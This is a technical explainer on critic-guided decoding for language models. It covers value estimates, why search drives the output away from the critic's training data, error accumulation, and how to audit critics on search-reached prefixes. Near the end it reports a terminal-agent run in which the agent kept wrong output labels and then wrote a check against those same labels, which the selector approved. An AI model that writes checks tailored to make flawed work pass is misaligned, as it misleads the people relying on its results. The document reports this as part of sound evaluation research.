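# Trusting learned value estimates when search takes a language model beyond the critic's training data

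## How a critic steers a language model, and what it learns from

A large language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Guided decoding changes this process without changing the model's weights. A second learned model, the critic, scores the unfinished text, and the scores affect which continuations are kept. Developers have used guided decoding to make text less toxic or more formal, to solve competition mathematics problems and to find formal proofs. Part of its appeal is that it saves computation. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered a language model of 70 billion parameters with a critic of one billion, without retraining the large model.

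Developers usually train the critic on text from the base model, the language model before any steering. Search then looks for text that the critic scores unusually high, and such text may look little like anything in the training data. This can make the scores harder to trust, and how far anyone can rely on them depends first on what quantity the critic estimates. Defining that quantity requires concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect reward.

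### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, picks an action and reaches a new state. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. For text, the state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the text generated so far. The action is the next token or block of tokens, and the new state is the old prefix with the action appended. Appending "therefore" to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The base model is one policy, and the base model with a critic attached is another.

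*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives every token a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score of the whole answer. In mathematics, that score can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Chat assistants have no such test, so developers train a reward model to score finished answers, typically using people's choices between pairs of answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this an "outcome reward model". Its score only stands in for the true reward, which is based on what the designer wants, an answer that is in fact helpful, harmless, or correct.

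The value of a prefix is the expected final reward if a stated policy finishes the text, so it depends on the policy. If the base model correctly completes a half-written solution in two attempts out of ten, the prefix has a value of 0.2 under the base model. A guided system that avoids the base model's most common mistake might succeed in seven attempts out of ten, which would make the value 0.7 under that policy. Mudgal and colleagues define value under the base model, and the usual critic estimates the same quantity because its developers can sample base-model completions. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) would prefer the value under the best possible policy, but they point out that nobody has that policy to sample from.

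A critic is any learned model that scores prefixes, but some critics do not estimate value. A process reward model judges whether the steps so far are correct. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, contrast this with a value model, which predicts the final reward those steps are likely to lead to. The two can disagree when the steps so far are correct but the base model never completes the solution from there. The names used in the literature do not reliably distinguish them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that Math-Shepherd, a well-known "process reward model", learned from repeated completions of each step and so is closer to a value model. It therefore helps to check a ready-made critic's training labels before adopting it.

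### The distribution that steering aims for

Designers rarely want the highest reward at any price, since they also want to keep the base model's fluency and knowledge. The usual compromise maximises expected reward minus a penalty: β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The solution has a simple form:

target(answer) ∝ base(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / β)

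When β is large, the target hardly differs from the base model. As β shrinks, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Sampling from the target is hard because there are far too many possible answers to list. One method is to draw whole answers from the base model and accept each with a probability that rises with its reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the running time of this method grows with the coverage coefficient, here the largest ratio of target probability to base probability over all answers. If an answer consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, only one sequence is acceptable, and the base model makes each choice by tossing a fair coin, the coefficient is 2 to the power 20, and finding the acceptable sequence takes about a million draws on average.

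An exact critic makes the problem easy. Let W(prefix) be the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's completions of that prefix. Then the system can sample from the target one token at a time:

target(next token | prefix) ∝ base(next token | prefix) × W(prefix + next token)

This follows from how the target weights add up. Before normalising, the weights of all answers that begin with a given prefix sum to base(prefix) × W(prefix). The target probability of a next token is the share of that sum that comes from answers continuing with that token, which is what the rule computes. In the coin example, unacceptable sequences have zero weight, so W drops to zero at the first wrong toss. The system rejects each wrong toss as it occurs and finishes after about forty draws.

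W differs from the expected reward and can favour a different token. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely under the base model. One always leads to a reward of 0.5, and the other leads to 1 half the time and to 0 otherwise. Their expected rewards are equal, but at β = 0.25, W is about 7.4 for the first token and 27.8 for the second, so the second has a 79% probability under the target. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier systems, including Controlled Decoding, for steering by expected reward, and they prove that in some simple cases this fails to maximise reward or strays far from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues do prove optimality, but for a more restrictive objective defined token by token. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, W can be calculated from the chance of success p as 1 − p + p × exp(1/β). For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues train the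 critic to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, from which W can be calculated for any β.

### How the critic learns

In the standard method, developers sample answers from the base model, score each finished answer, label every prefix of an answer with that answer's score, and train a network to predict the label from the prefix. A correct opening line is therefore labelled 0 if the solution fails. But the prediction that minimises squared error is an average, and Yu and colleagues prove that the best-fitting score for a prefix is the share of correct answers among the sampled solutions that begin with it. With enough samples, that share approaches the base model's chance of success from that prefix. To learn W, developers use exp(reward/β) as the label instead. In practice, a long prefix seldom occurs twice in any sample, so the network has to generalise from similar prefixes,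 and the proof does not cover how well it will do so.

Yang and Klein (2021) had already trained a classifier this way in *FUDGE*, using every prefix to predict whether the finished text would have an attribute such as formality. Mudgal and colleagues also train a critic to make a prefix's value equal the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This lets them use text from other sources, though the critic still estimates values for the base model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects to pulling every prefix towards one shared score. It requires only that the predictions match the score in aggregate, so they can vary from token to token. Yu and colleagues' proof implies that the ordinary recipe would separate good prefixes from bad ones with unlimited data, so the case for this change must rest on how noisy realistic samples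 are.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran the recipe on a large scale. For each of some 45,000 mathematics problems, they sampled 14 partial solutions from four DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each at four random points, and had the 1.5-billion model finish from there. After filtering, they had 2.5 million labelled examples. Their critic therefore estimates the chance that the *smallest* model would finish correctly, whichever model wrote the prefix, but they used it to steer larger models too. Across four competition sets, search with the critic beat majority voting by six points with the 1.5-billion model (45.7% against 39.7%) and by almost as much with a 7-billion model. With the 14-billion model the gain fell to 1.4 points, and on one set of thirty problems search did worse than voting, 59.6% against 67.0%. The larger model also had a smaller sampling budget and less room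 to improve, so the mismatch between models is only one possible explanation.

### Four ways to use the scores

Token reweighting follows the sampling rule most closely. At each step, the system multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by a factor computed from the critic's score, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples a token from them. Yang and Klein did this for only the 200 most probable tokens to save computation. In one test, the model had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that scans, rhymes and ends a sentence. GPT-2 Medium succeeded 0% of the time unsteered, 21% after fine-tuning and 44% with the critic. The text became less fluent, however, as its perplexity (roughly, how improbable it is under another language model) rose from 44 to 71.

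Blockwise best-of-K is coarser than steering each token. The base model writes K continuations of a fixed length, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats from there. With this method, Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of choosing the best from a set of complete answers, using up to ten times fewer candidates.

Step-level beam search develops several partial answers at once. In Yu and colleagues' version, the base model extends b partial solutions into K candidates, each one reasoning step longer, and the search keeps the b candidates with the highest scores for the next round. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Taking the most probable token each time solved 11% of the puzzles, a majority vote over 100 complete attempts solved 11.7%, and beam search with 20 candidates per step solved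 78.7%.

Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead before committing to a token. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it with a value model that most developers discard, a by-product of fine-tuning with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. They run many simulations from the current prefix, each in four stages:

- Select: walk down the tree of continuations, at each point taking the token with the highest sum of estimated value and an exploration bonus. The bonus is large for tokens that the policy finds probable and the search has seldom tried.
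- Expand: on reaching an unexplored prefix, add the policy's most probable next tokens as branches.
- Evaluate: score that prefix with the critic.
- Backup: fold the score into the running averages of every prefix on the path back to the start.

The system then chooses the next token according to how often the simulations visited each branch. On the task of continuing a negative passage positively, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points over ordinary sampling from the same fine-tuned model. The critic still estimates the reward that model would get without search.

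Two systems from 2026 show current practice. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One network of 1.7 billion parameters both proposes steps and estimates how much of the proof remains. It was trained on proofs that earlier searches found and Lean verified. On the miniF2F test set, it solves 79.9% of the problems in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32). Lean checks each finished proof again, so a bad estimate can waste search time but cannot get a false proof accepted. *KARL* (Databricks, 2026) trains a critic for an agent that answers questions by searching documents, using the agent's own runs as training data. Each search keeps the better of two candidates at every step, and several searches run in parallel, then vote on the answer with weights set by the critic's scores. This method scored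 70.4 on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, against 57.0 for the agent without it. Returning the run that the critic rated highest did worse than the vote.

### Learning from a fixed record

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts on its estimates and corrects them when they prove wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot try actions and must find the best policy it can from a fixed set of states, actions and rewards that another policy collected. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where a program can study the treatment histories of past patients but cannot experiment on new ones. They say the difficulty lies in answering "what if" questions. To outdo the doctors in the record, a policy must at some point do something they did not, and the record does not show what would have followed, so an overly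 optimistic estimate of an untried treatment goes uncorrected.

A language-model critic is in much the same position. Its record consists of the base model's answers, and guided decoding departs from them by design. Zhou and colleagues observe that a critic that is accurate on the base model's text may not be accurate on the text produced under its guidance. Unlike a hospital, which cannot return a patient to an earlier state and try another treatment, a developer can hand any prefix back to the base model, let it finish and score the result. When the record stays fixed, the reason is usually budget or habit, unless every score needs a human judge.

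### Overestimates and underestimates

When a critic overestimates a prefix, search builds on it, and the finished text turns out worse than the score predicted. These errors tend to be discovered because the system finishes the text and someone can check it. When a critic underestimates a prefix, search discards it, so the good continuation is never written and there is nothing to check. A final check on the finished answer, such as Lean's, therefore catches the results of overestimates but cannot recover a proof that the search abandoned halfway. Pessimism means deliberately scoring low where training data are thin, which reduces overestimates but produces more underestimates.

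Whether a score is too high or too low also depends on what it is compared with. A critic may predict the base model's average reward perfectly and still undervalue a prefix for the guided system, as with the half-solution worth 0.2 under the base model and 0.7 under the guided system. It may also predict a reward model's score perfectly in a region where that score is itself too high. Search will then produce answers that both models rate highly but the designer does not want.

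## Why low error on the training data does not protect a search

Developers usually test a critic on base-model answers held out from its training. A low error on this test means the critic's scores are close to the true values for most of what the base model writes. But search favors answers the critic overrates, even if the base model would rarely write them.

### The winner's score is too high

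Suppose the base model proposes K continuations with the same true value, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The scores are right on average across all the continuations, but the continuation with the highest score is the one with the largest error, so its score is too high. Its expected error is 0.56 standard deviations for K = 2, 1.4 for K = 8 and 2.3 for K = 64. If each continuation succeeds half the time and the standard deviation is 0.1, the highest score will average 0.64 for K = 8 and 0.73 for K = 64.

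If all the continuations have the same true value, choosing the one with the highest score does not make the output worse. When the true values also vary, search improves the output, but only part of the winner's lead in score is real. If values and errors are both normal with the same spread, half of that lead is real on average. With eight continuations, the winner is then about one standard deviation better than a typical one, and its score overstates its value by about the same amount. An error that shifts all K scores equally does not affect the choice.

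Search can go wrong when the critic is less accurate on some continuations than on others. Suppose that seven of eight continuations resemble the training data. Each has a true value of 0.6, and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.05. The eighth is unusual, with a true value of only 0.4 and an error standard deviation of 0.3. If the critic were as accurate on the eighth as on the rest, the eighth would almost never have the highest score. With the larger error, it has the highest score about 19% of the time, so search selects it more often than random choice would, even though it is the worst of the eight. When it is selected, its score is far too high, because it has to beat the best of the other seven scores, which averages 0.67. Search therefore favours continuations on which the critic is unreliable, and these are likely to be the ones least like its training data.

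Guided decoding chooses among candidates at every step, but a system that chooses only once, among complete answers, has the same problem. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the success of such a system depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

### Search finds rare errors

Suppose the critic is accurate except on one continuation in a thousand, which it scores 0.8 too high. This adds only 0.0006 to its mean squared error. If the developers test it against the 0-or-1 outcomes of finished answers, the randomness of those outcomes can add as much as 0.25, so they wouldn't notice the increase. A test set of a thousand continuations has a 37% chance of containing no overrated ones.

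When the base model writes an ordinary answer of ten steps, it produces an overrated continuation with probability 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, and the overrating has no effect because no score affects the text. A search that scores 64 continuations at each of ten steps scores 640 in all, so the probability that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.999^640, or about 47%. The search will probably keep any overrated continuation it scores. A beam search can later drop it in favour of another partial answer if the critic scores the next few prefixes correctly, but blockwise best-of-K has only one prefix and must continue from it.

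The same arithmetic suggests that a wider search is not always better. With eight continuations per step instead of 64, the chance of meeting an overrated one is about 8%, so going from eight to 64 makes this about six times as likely. The benefit of more candidates grows slowly. If the true values are normally distributed, even a perfect critic would gain only 2.3 standard deviations per step with 64 candidates, compared with 1.4 with eight. These figures assume that the rate of overrated continuations stays at one in a thousand, but it may well rise as the search moves into less familiar text.

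### Small shifts multiply over many steps

A single choice among eight continuations keeps the text fairly close to what the base model would write. If the base model writes a continuation with probability p, best-of-8 can output it only if at least one of the eight draws produces it, which happens with probability at most 8p. One step can therefore multiply a continuation's probability by at most eight, and it comes close to this limit when the continuation is rare and the critic scores it above all others. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so ten steps can multiply it by up to 8^10, or about a billion.

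That is the largest possible increase for any one text. The average shift is smaller, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures it. For each text that the guided system writes, divide the guided probability by the base probability and take the logarithm; the divergence is the average of the results. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. To calculate it for one step, rank each continuation by the share u of base-model continuations that score below it. For the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n, so its density is n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

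KL per step ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had given it as the exact value. For n = 8, the bound is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats. The divergences of successive steps add up, so the total over ten steps is at most about 12 nats.

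At that limit, a typical guided text is about 170,000 times more probable than it was under the base model. A system that chose once among complete answers would need to generate about 460,000 of them to move equally far. Best-of-8 at every step generates only about as much text as eight complete answers, but choosing once among eight complete answers moves the output by at most 1.2 nats. Stepwise search moves the output far with little computation, so it also quickly takes the output away from the critic's training data.

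The factor of a billion limits what a developer can infer from testing the critic on base-model text. If the critic's average error on that text is ε, its average error on the search's outputs could be as large as 8^10 × ε. By this argument alone, guaranteeing an average error below 0.1 on the search's outputs would require an average error below about one in ten billion on base-model text.

Better guarantees are possible when extreme errors are rare enough. Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, show that the gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence if the reward under the base model has sub-Gaussian tails (roughly, extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution). The same argument applies to the critic's error, which is also a number attached to each text. If the error is normally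 distributed on base-model text, a KL divergence of 12 nats can raise its average by at most 4.9 standard deviations. But a critic that is nearly always accurate and occasionally very wrong has errors with much heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, so the bound does not protect against them.

### A ten per cent error in a three-letter language

Rohatgi and colleagues study how an imperfect critic affects the output when the system uses the critic's scores in the exact sampling rule. In their examples, the target distribution can weight answers by any non-negative number, not only by exp(reward/β).

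In one example, the base model chooses each letter from a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. The true value of a prefix without a c is therefore (2/3)^k, where k is the number of letters still to come, and the target distribution is uniform over all strings of a's and b's. The critic is exact except that it multiplies the value by 1 + ε whenever the prefix ends in a. The system still never writes c, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

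With ε = 0.1, the probability of writing an a is 52.4%. In a string of 100 letters, the system writes about 52 a's instead of 50, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 10,000 letters it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the usual variation is only about 50 either way. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. By then the two distributions hardly overlap, although no score was more than 10% too high. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length until it nears its maximum.

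Every string the system writes is still acceptable, so someone who wants only a correct answer loses nothing. But the strings are less varied, and at 10,000 letters, one with equal numbers of a's and b's is about 85,000 times rarer than it should be. In a second version, where the objective includes the penalty for departing from the base model, the shortfall grows in proportion to length.

The errors accumulate because the critic's score for a prefix can differ from its average score over the possible next tokens. The system computes each token's probability by multiplying its base probability by the score of the new prefix, then dividing by the average score over all possible next tokens. If that average always equaled the current prefix's score, then in the product of the probabilities across all steps, each intermediate score would appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator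 and cancel, leaving only the scores at the start and the end. In the three-letter example, the critic's score is (1 + ε) times the true value after an a and exactly right after a b, but the average over the next letters is (1 + ε/2) times the true value in both cases. The product therefore keeps a factor slightly above one for every a and slightly below one for every b.

Rohatgi and colleagues call a critic consistent if its scores fit together in this way, and they prove that a consistent critic's errors do not grow with length. Ordinary regression on final outcomes does not ensure consistency. An implicit critic, defined as the ratio between the probabilities of two language models, is automatically consistent, though it may be harder to learn. The researchers suggest that this consistency could explain why earlier experiments found implicit critics better at guiding individual tokens.

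The paper also repeats the three-letter task with trained critics, using 500 to 10,000 sampled answers and strings of five to ten letters. Token-by-token sampling ended up further from the target than the paper's backtracking algorithm, and the gap grew with string length. Such errors therefore also arise in training, at least for small networks on a toy problem.

### Recognising a mistake one step too late

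In another example, a critic gives no guidance even though its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two. The base model generates a string of zeros and ones, each with equal probability, and the reward is the share of ones. Rohatgi and colleagues set β so that the target generates a one 73% of the time. The critic scores each prefix with the correct value of the prefix one token shorter. Both options for the next token therefore get the same score, and the system continues to choose them with equal probability. The average reward stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.73.

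Real critics may well have such delays, since a completed step is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. For example, a critic might recognise an algebra mistake only after the solution has stated an absurd result. To test this, Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the base model writes blocks of four or five bits. Every bit in a block is random except the last, which is 0 if the number of ones before it is even and 1 if it is odd. An answer is correct if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit therefore settles whether a block is right, but to judge the block at that point, the critic has to work out whether the number of ones is even or odd, which is hard for neural networks to learn. After the last bit is written, the critic can judge the block by reading that bit alone.

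The trained critics learned to score completed blocks long before they learned to score the decisive bit. At that stage, a critic detects every mistake immediately after the system makes it. If the system cannot go back, it must guess once per block, and with ten blocks it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The task shows that standard training can produce such a delay without any unusual noise in the data. Because the task was designed to produce a delay, it does not indicate how common delays are in ordinary text.

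### An error the base model almost never encounters

The examples so far do not show whether a better algorithm could make use of the same critic. Rohatgi and colleagues also construct a case in which no algorithm can, even though the critic's average error on base-model text is tiny.

Suppose that an answer has 40 binary tokens and the base model chooses each by a fair coin toss. One good answer, which consists of 20 zeros followed by a secret string of 20 tokens, has a weight of about 1. The other answers that begin with 20 zeros, of which there are about a million, each have a weight of about one millionth. All remaining answers have a weight of zero. The target therefore gives half its probability to the good answer and spreads the other half over the million low-weight answers.

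The critic is exactly right for the first 20 tokens. After that, it gives every prefix that began with 20 zeros a score of one millionth, whether or not the prefix follows the secret string. The true value of a prefix that does follow it is three times its score at token 21 and about a million times its score at token 40. But the base model begins with 20 zeros only once in a million attempts, and it must then also follow the secret string. The average ratio of true value to score under the base model therefore differs from 1 by only about one part in a million.

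Search leads the system to where the critic fails. The scores for the first half are correct, so the system easily writes 20 zeros. After that, all scores are equal. Neither the critic nor the base model contains any information about the secret string, so for at least one possible secret, the chance of producing the good answer is no better than one in a million, however the algorithm uses them. A final check on finished answers could identify the good one, but finding it would still take about half a million attempts on average, doubling for every two tokens added to the answer.

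The critic underestimates the good answer here, so pessimism would only lower that answer's score further. Raising the scores of all unfamiliar prefixes would not help either, because the search already reaches the right region but has no basis for choosing among a million continuations. Only new data or a test of the answers can supply the missing information about that region.

The size of an error relative to the true value matters more than its absolute size. In a related example, only one string of 40 tokens is acceptable, and the critic returns zero for every prefix of up to 20 tokens and the exact value for longer ones. No score is wrong by more than one millionth, but the search has no guidance for the first 20 tokens, so it finds the right beginning once in a million attempts. On hard problems, where the base model rarely succeeds from any prefix, search depends on differences between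 very small values, which barely affect squared error.

### Low error under both the base model and the target

Rohatgi and colleagues show in *Theorem D.1* that low mean squared error does not protect a search even when it holds under both the training distribution and the target distribution, where the search should end up. They measure the error in β × log W, which puts the critic's estimate on the same 0-to-1 scale as the reward.

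In the construction for answers of 100 binary tokens, the base model starts with 0 only once in a hundred million times and otherwise with 1. It then picks each later token uniformly at random. The target starts with 0 half the time. After a 1, it also picks the remaining tokens at random, but after a 0 it follows a secret string almost perfectly. The critic is exactly right after a 1, but after a 0 it scores every prefix as if it had followed the secret string.

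The critic's errors all lie on prefixes that begin with 0 and then depart from the secret string. The base model almost never reaches these prefixes because it almost never begins with 0. The target often begins with 0, but it then stays on the secret string, where the scores are right. The root mean squared error is therefore at most 0.001 under both distributions. However, a search without access to the string will reach the wrongly scored prefixes at once. The target gives about half its probability to the secret answer, but no algorithm that relies only on the base model and this critic can guarantee that answer more than a negligible probability.

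In this construction, texts that begin with 1 have a reward of about 0.50, and the secret answer has a reward of about 0.52. Texts that begin with 0 and continue at random average about 0.28. A system that follows the critic's scores begins with 0 half the time and then writes random tokens, so its average reward is 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the base model without guidance.

The construction uses a β of about 0.0003, so an error of 0.001 is several times β and less negligible than it looks, although this ratio shrinks for longer answers. The theorem also does not cover algorithms that can check the true reward of a finished answer. Rohatgi and colleagues expect these algorithms to still need very many attempts but do not prove it. They note that low squared error on base-model text does support a guarantee for a system that chooses only once among complete answers, so the difficulty comes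 from having many steps.

Here the critic overestimates, so pessimism would help. Lower scores after a first 0 would keep the search among texts worth 0.50, though it would miss one worth 0.52. In the 40-token example, the same correction makes the good answer even harder to find. A developer who knows only that the average error is small cannot tell which situation applies.

These results rule out a general proof that low average error leads to good search, but they don't imply that trained critics usually fail. How often they fail has to be measured. Rohatgi and colleagues chose the critics in these constructions by hand to defeat search, and they hid the good answer in a string that nothing else in the problem helps to identify. In ordinary text, a good continuation often shares features with continuations in the critic's training data, so a network may score it correctly even if the base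 model would hardly ever write it.

### When guided steps beat the base model

A more direct condition concerns the steps the guided system takes. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. At each turn, one language model proposes N commands, and a second model, the selector, picks one to run. The analysis uses the advantage of a step, which is how much the step raises or lowers the base model's expected final reward. If the base model would succeed 40% of the time from the current prefix and 45% of the time from the prefix extended by the step, the step's advantage is 0.05.

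Adding up the advantages of all the steps in a text cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final reward minus the base model's expected reward at the start. Averaged over the texts that the guided system writes, this sum therefore equals the system's improvement over the base model. Bhandari and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards that count for less the later they arrive. They conclude in *Proposition 2* that guidance does at least as well as the base model if the average advantage of the selected steps is not negative. This average is taken over the states that the guided system visits, so good choices on the base model's own prefixes are not enough.

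They also write the average advantage as the gain a perfect selector would get from the N candidates, minus the loss from not always picking the best one. Suppose a perfect selector would gain three percentage points per step, and the critic loses two of them on prefixes from the base model. The critic then seems to add one point per step. If it loses four points on the prefixes that search visits, each step instead lowers the success rate by one point, and ten steps lower it by ten.

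A random pick from the base model's proposals is an ordinary sample from that model, so picking at random gives up only the gain a perfect selector would bring. Best-of-N therefore lowers the average reward below the base model's only if the selector does worse than chance over the states it visits. Independent noise of equal size cannot cause this, but systematic errors can. In the 100-token construction, writing 0 as the first token has an advantage of about −0.22, and the system does so half the time, which accounts for the whole loss of 0.11.

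Beating the base model is a low bar, however. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search with an exact critic beats the base model but still misses nearly all the available reward. Answers are 20 binary tokens long, and every answer that begins with 1 has a reward of 0.002. An answer that begins with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten tokens are all zeros, and 0 otherwise. The base model picks each token with equal probability, so its expected reward after an initial 0 is only about 0.001. A beam search that keeps up to 512 partial answers therefore discards every one that begins with 0 and gets a reward of 0.002. Sampling complete answers in proportion to their base-model probability times their reward would average about a third. The critic's scores are correct only as estimates of the reward when the base model completes the answer.

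Bhandari and colleagues found that selection helped in practice. They tested two generators with two selectors on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, and ran each combination four times. Averaged over the selectors, the share of attempts solved by the smaller generator, Qwen3.6-35B, rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates per turn and 55.2% with eight. For the larger one, K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. Selection took 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens. By the argument above, the selected commands must have had a positive average advantage on the states the agents visited. But the selectors were general-purpose models that can solve more of these tasks than the generators, and they had not been trained on the generators' own attempts. A small critic trained only on base-model text might not do as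 well.

One of the failures shows a systematic error in an ordinary task. The agent had to merge user data from three files and label the values in a report "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Without a selector, Qwen3.6 succeeded in all four runs. With one, it had eight candidate commands at the fourth turn. Five wrote a script with the right labels but did not run it. The selector picked another, which used the labels "a", "b" and "c", on the grounds that it ran its script immediately. When the script crashed, the agent fixed the crash but kept the wrong labels. It then wrote a check that tested the report against those labels, and the selector approved the submission. The selectors generally preferred commands that changed or ran something to commands that only inspected files, and across the benchmark this preference was associated with shorter and more successful attempts.

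## Measuring the critic's error on the prefixes search reaches

A developer can measure the critic's accuracy on text that search produces by taking prefixes from the search, having a language model finish each one several times, and comparing the success rate with the critic's estimate. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested process reward models this way on prefixes from ordinary sampling, but the procedure works just as well on prefixes from search.

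### An audit in four steps

1. Run the guided system on problems that the critic's training data did not include, and log every candidate the critic scores. Record the score, the depth, the base model's probability for the prefix, the number of competing candidates, and whether the search kept the prefix. Run the base model without guidance on the same problems and log its prefixes too.
2. Draw random samples of the kept, the discarded and the unguided prefixes, and finish each prefix several times.
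3. Score the endings with a final check, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a known answer. If there is none, use people or an independent model as the judge. The reward model that supplied the critic's training labels is a poor choice, because the audit would then miss any error that the two share.
4. Subtract the share of successful endings from the critic's score for each prefix. Average these differences separately for each of the three samples, and break them down by depth, by base-model probability and by number of candidates.

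The unguided prefixes serve as a control group. Suppose the critic's scores are 0.1 too high on them and 0.3 too high on kept prefixes of the same depth. The problems are the same, so search accounts for the extra 0.2. Part of that is the usual bias from picking the highest score. The discarded prefixes show where the critic's scores were too low, which can't be seen in the system's output.

A prefix's probability under the base model falls as the prefix gets longer, so comparisons should use prefixes of similar length or the average log-probability per token. Even then, probability can miss the shift caused by search. For example, if the base model generates zeros and ones independently with equal probability, all strings of the same length are equally probable, so probability can't distinguish a string that search picked out of a million from an ordinary sample. In such cases, search depth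 and the number of candidates are more informative because together they show how much selection a prefix has been through.

Three standard measures summarise the differences. The Brier score is the average squared difference, and the positive Brier score counts only the overestimates. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean score and mean success across groups of prefixes with similar scores, weighted by group size. Park and colleagues measured all three for a widely used process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on text from six language models. The expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. Most of the squared error came from overestimates. With the smallest Llama model on MATH500, for example, they contributed 0.223 of a Brier score of 0.241. *Distributional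 Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also reports that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success.

Search, however, depends on the order of the scores. As Park and colleagues point out, a critic can be badly calibrated and still rank candidates perfectly. The audit should therefore also compare candidates from the same set. For each sampled set, it should complete both the candidate that the search kept and one drawn at random from the whole set, then average the difference in success across sets. If the base model writes the completions, this average estimates the mean advantage of the selected steps, and a negative value means that guidance is making the output worse.

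### Who should finish the text

Completions by the base model test whether the critic has learned its training target, while completions by the guided system measure the prefix's value when that system is used. Suppose the critic gives a score of 0.3 to the half-written solution that is worth 0.2 under the base model and 0.7 under the guided system. That score is 0.1 too high for the base model and 0.4 too low for the guided system. More base-model training data would correct the first error and make the second slightly worse.

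The auditor needs completions guided by the critic to find out whether discarding a prefix lost the system a correct answer. These take a lot of compute, since a search with eight candidates per step generates about eight times as much text as ordinary sampling. They also depend on the critic being tested. If the critic favors bad steps after a good prefix, every completion can fail, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the search was right to drop the prefix. A sensible compromise is to complete every sampled prefix with the base model alone, and a smaller subset with guided search as well.

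### How many completions are enough

The design that takes the least compute finishes each prefix once, or uses the ending it already has. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even an exact critic would show a decline, because an early prefix leaves more to chance, so the decline alone does not establish the paper's conclusion that the critic becomes less reliable further from the end. An exact critic's correlation equals the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the outcomes. If half of the early prefixes have a value of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, that is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or only 0.2. Once the answer is written, every value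 is 0 or 1 and the correlation should be 1, so the figure of 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence of error than the decline.

Sampling several completions per prefix separates the critic's error from chance, but a small sample can miss viable prefixes, meaning those that can still lead to a correct answer. Auditors usually call a prefix viable if at least one completion succeeds. If each completion has a 20% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 59% with four completions (1 − 0.8^4) and 97% with sixteen. If the chance is 5%, these probabilities fall to 19% and 56%. An auditor who samples four completions will therefore label many viable prefixes as unviable and miss that the search was wrong to discard them.

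Using few completions per prefix also inflates the measured error. If the critic correctly scores a prefix at 0.5, randomness alone produces a Brier score of 0.063 with four completions and 0.016 with sixteen. The average difference between score and success has no such bias, so it is better to estimate it by finishing many prefixes a few times each. Suppose that prefixes succeed 20% of the time, the critic's true errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the auditor can run 2,000 completions. Finishing 500 prefixes four times each estimates the average difference with a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.028 for 125 prefixes finished sixteen times each. The prefixes should come from many different problems, because the critic's errors tend to be similar on prefixes from the same problem.

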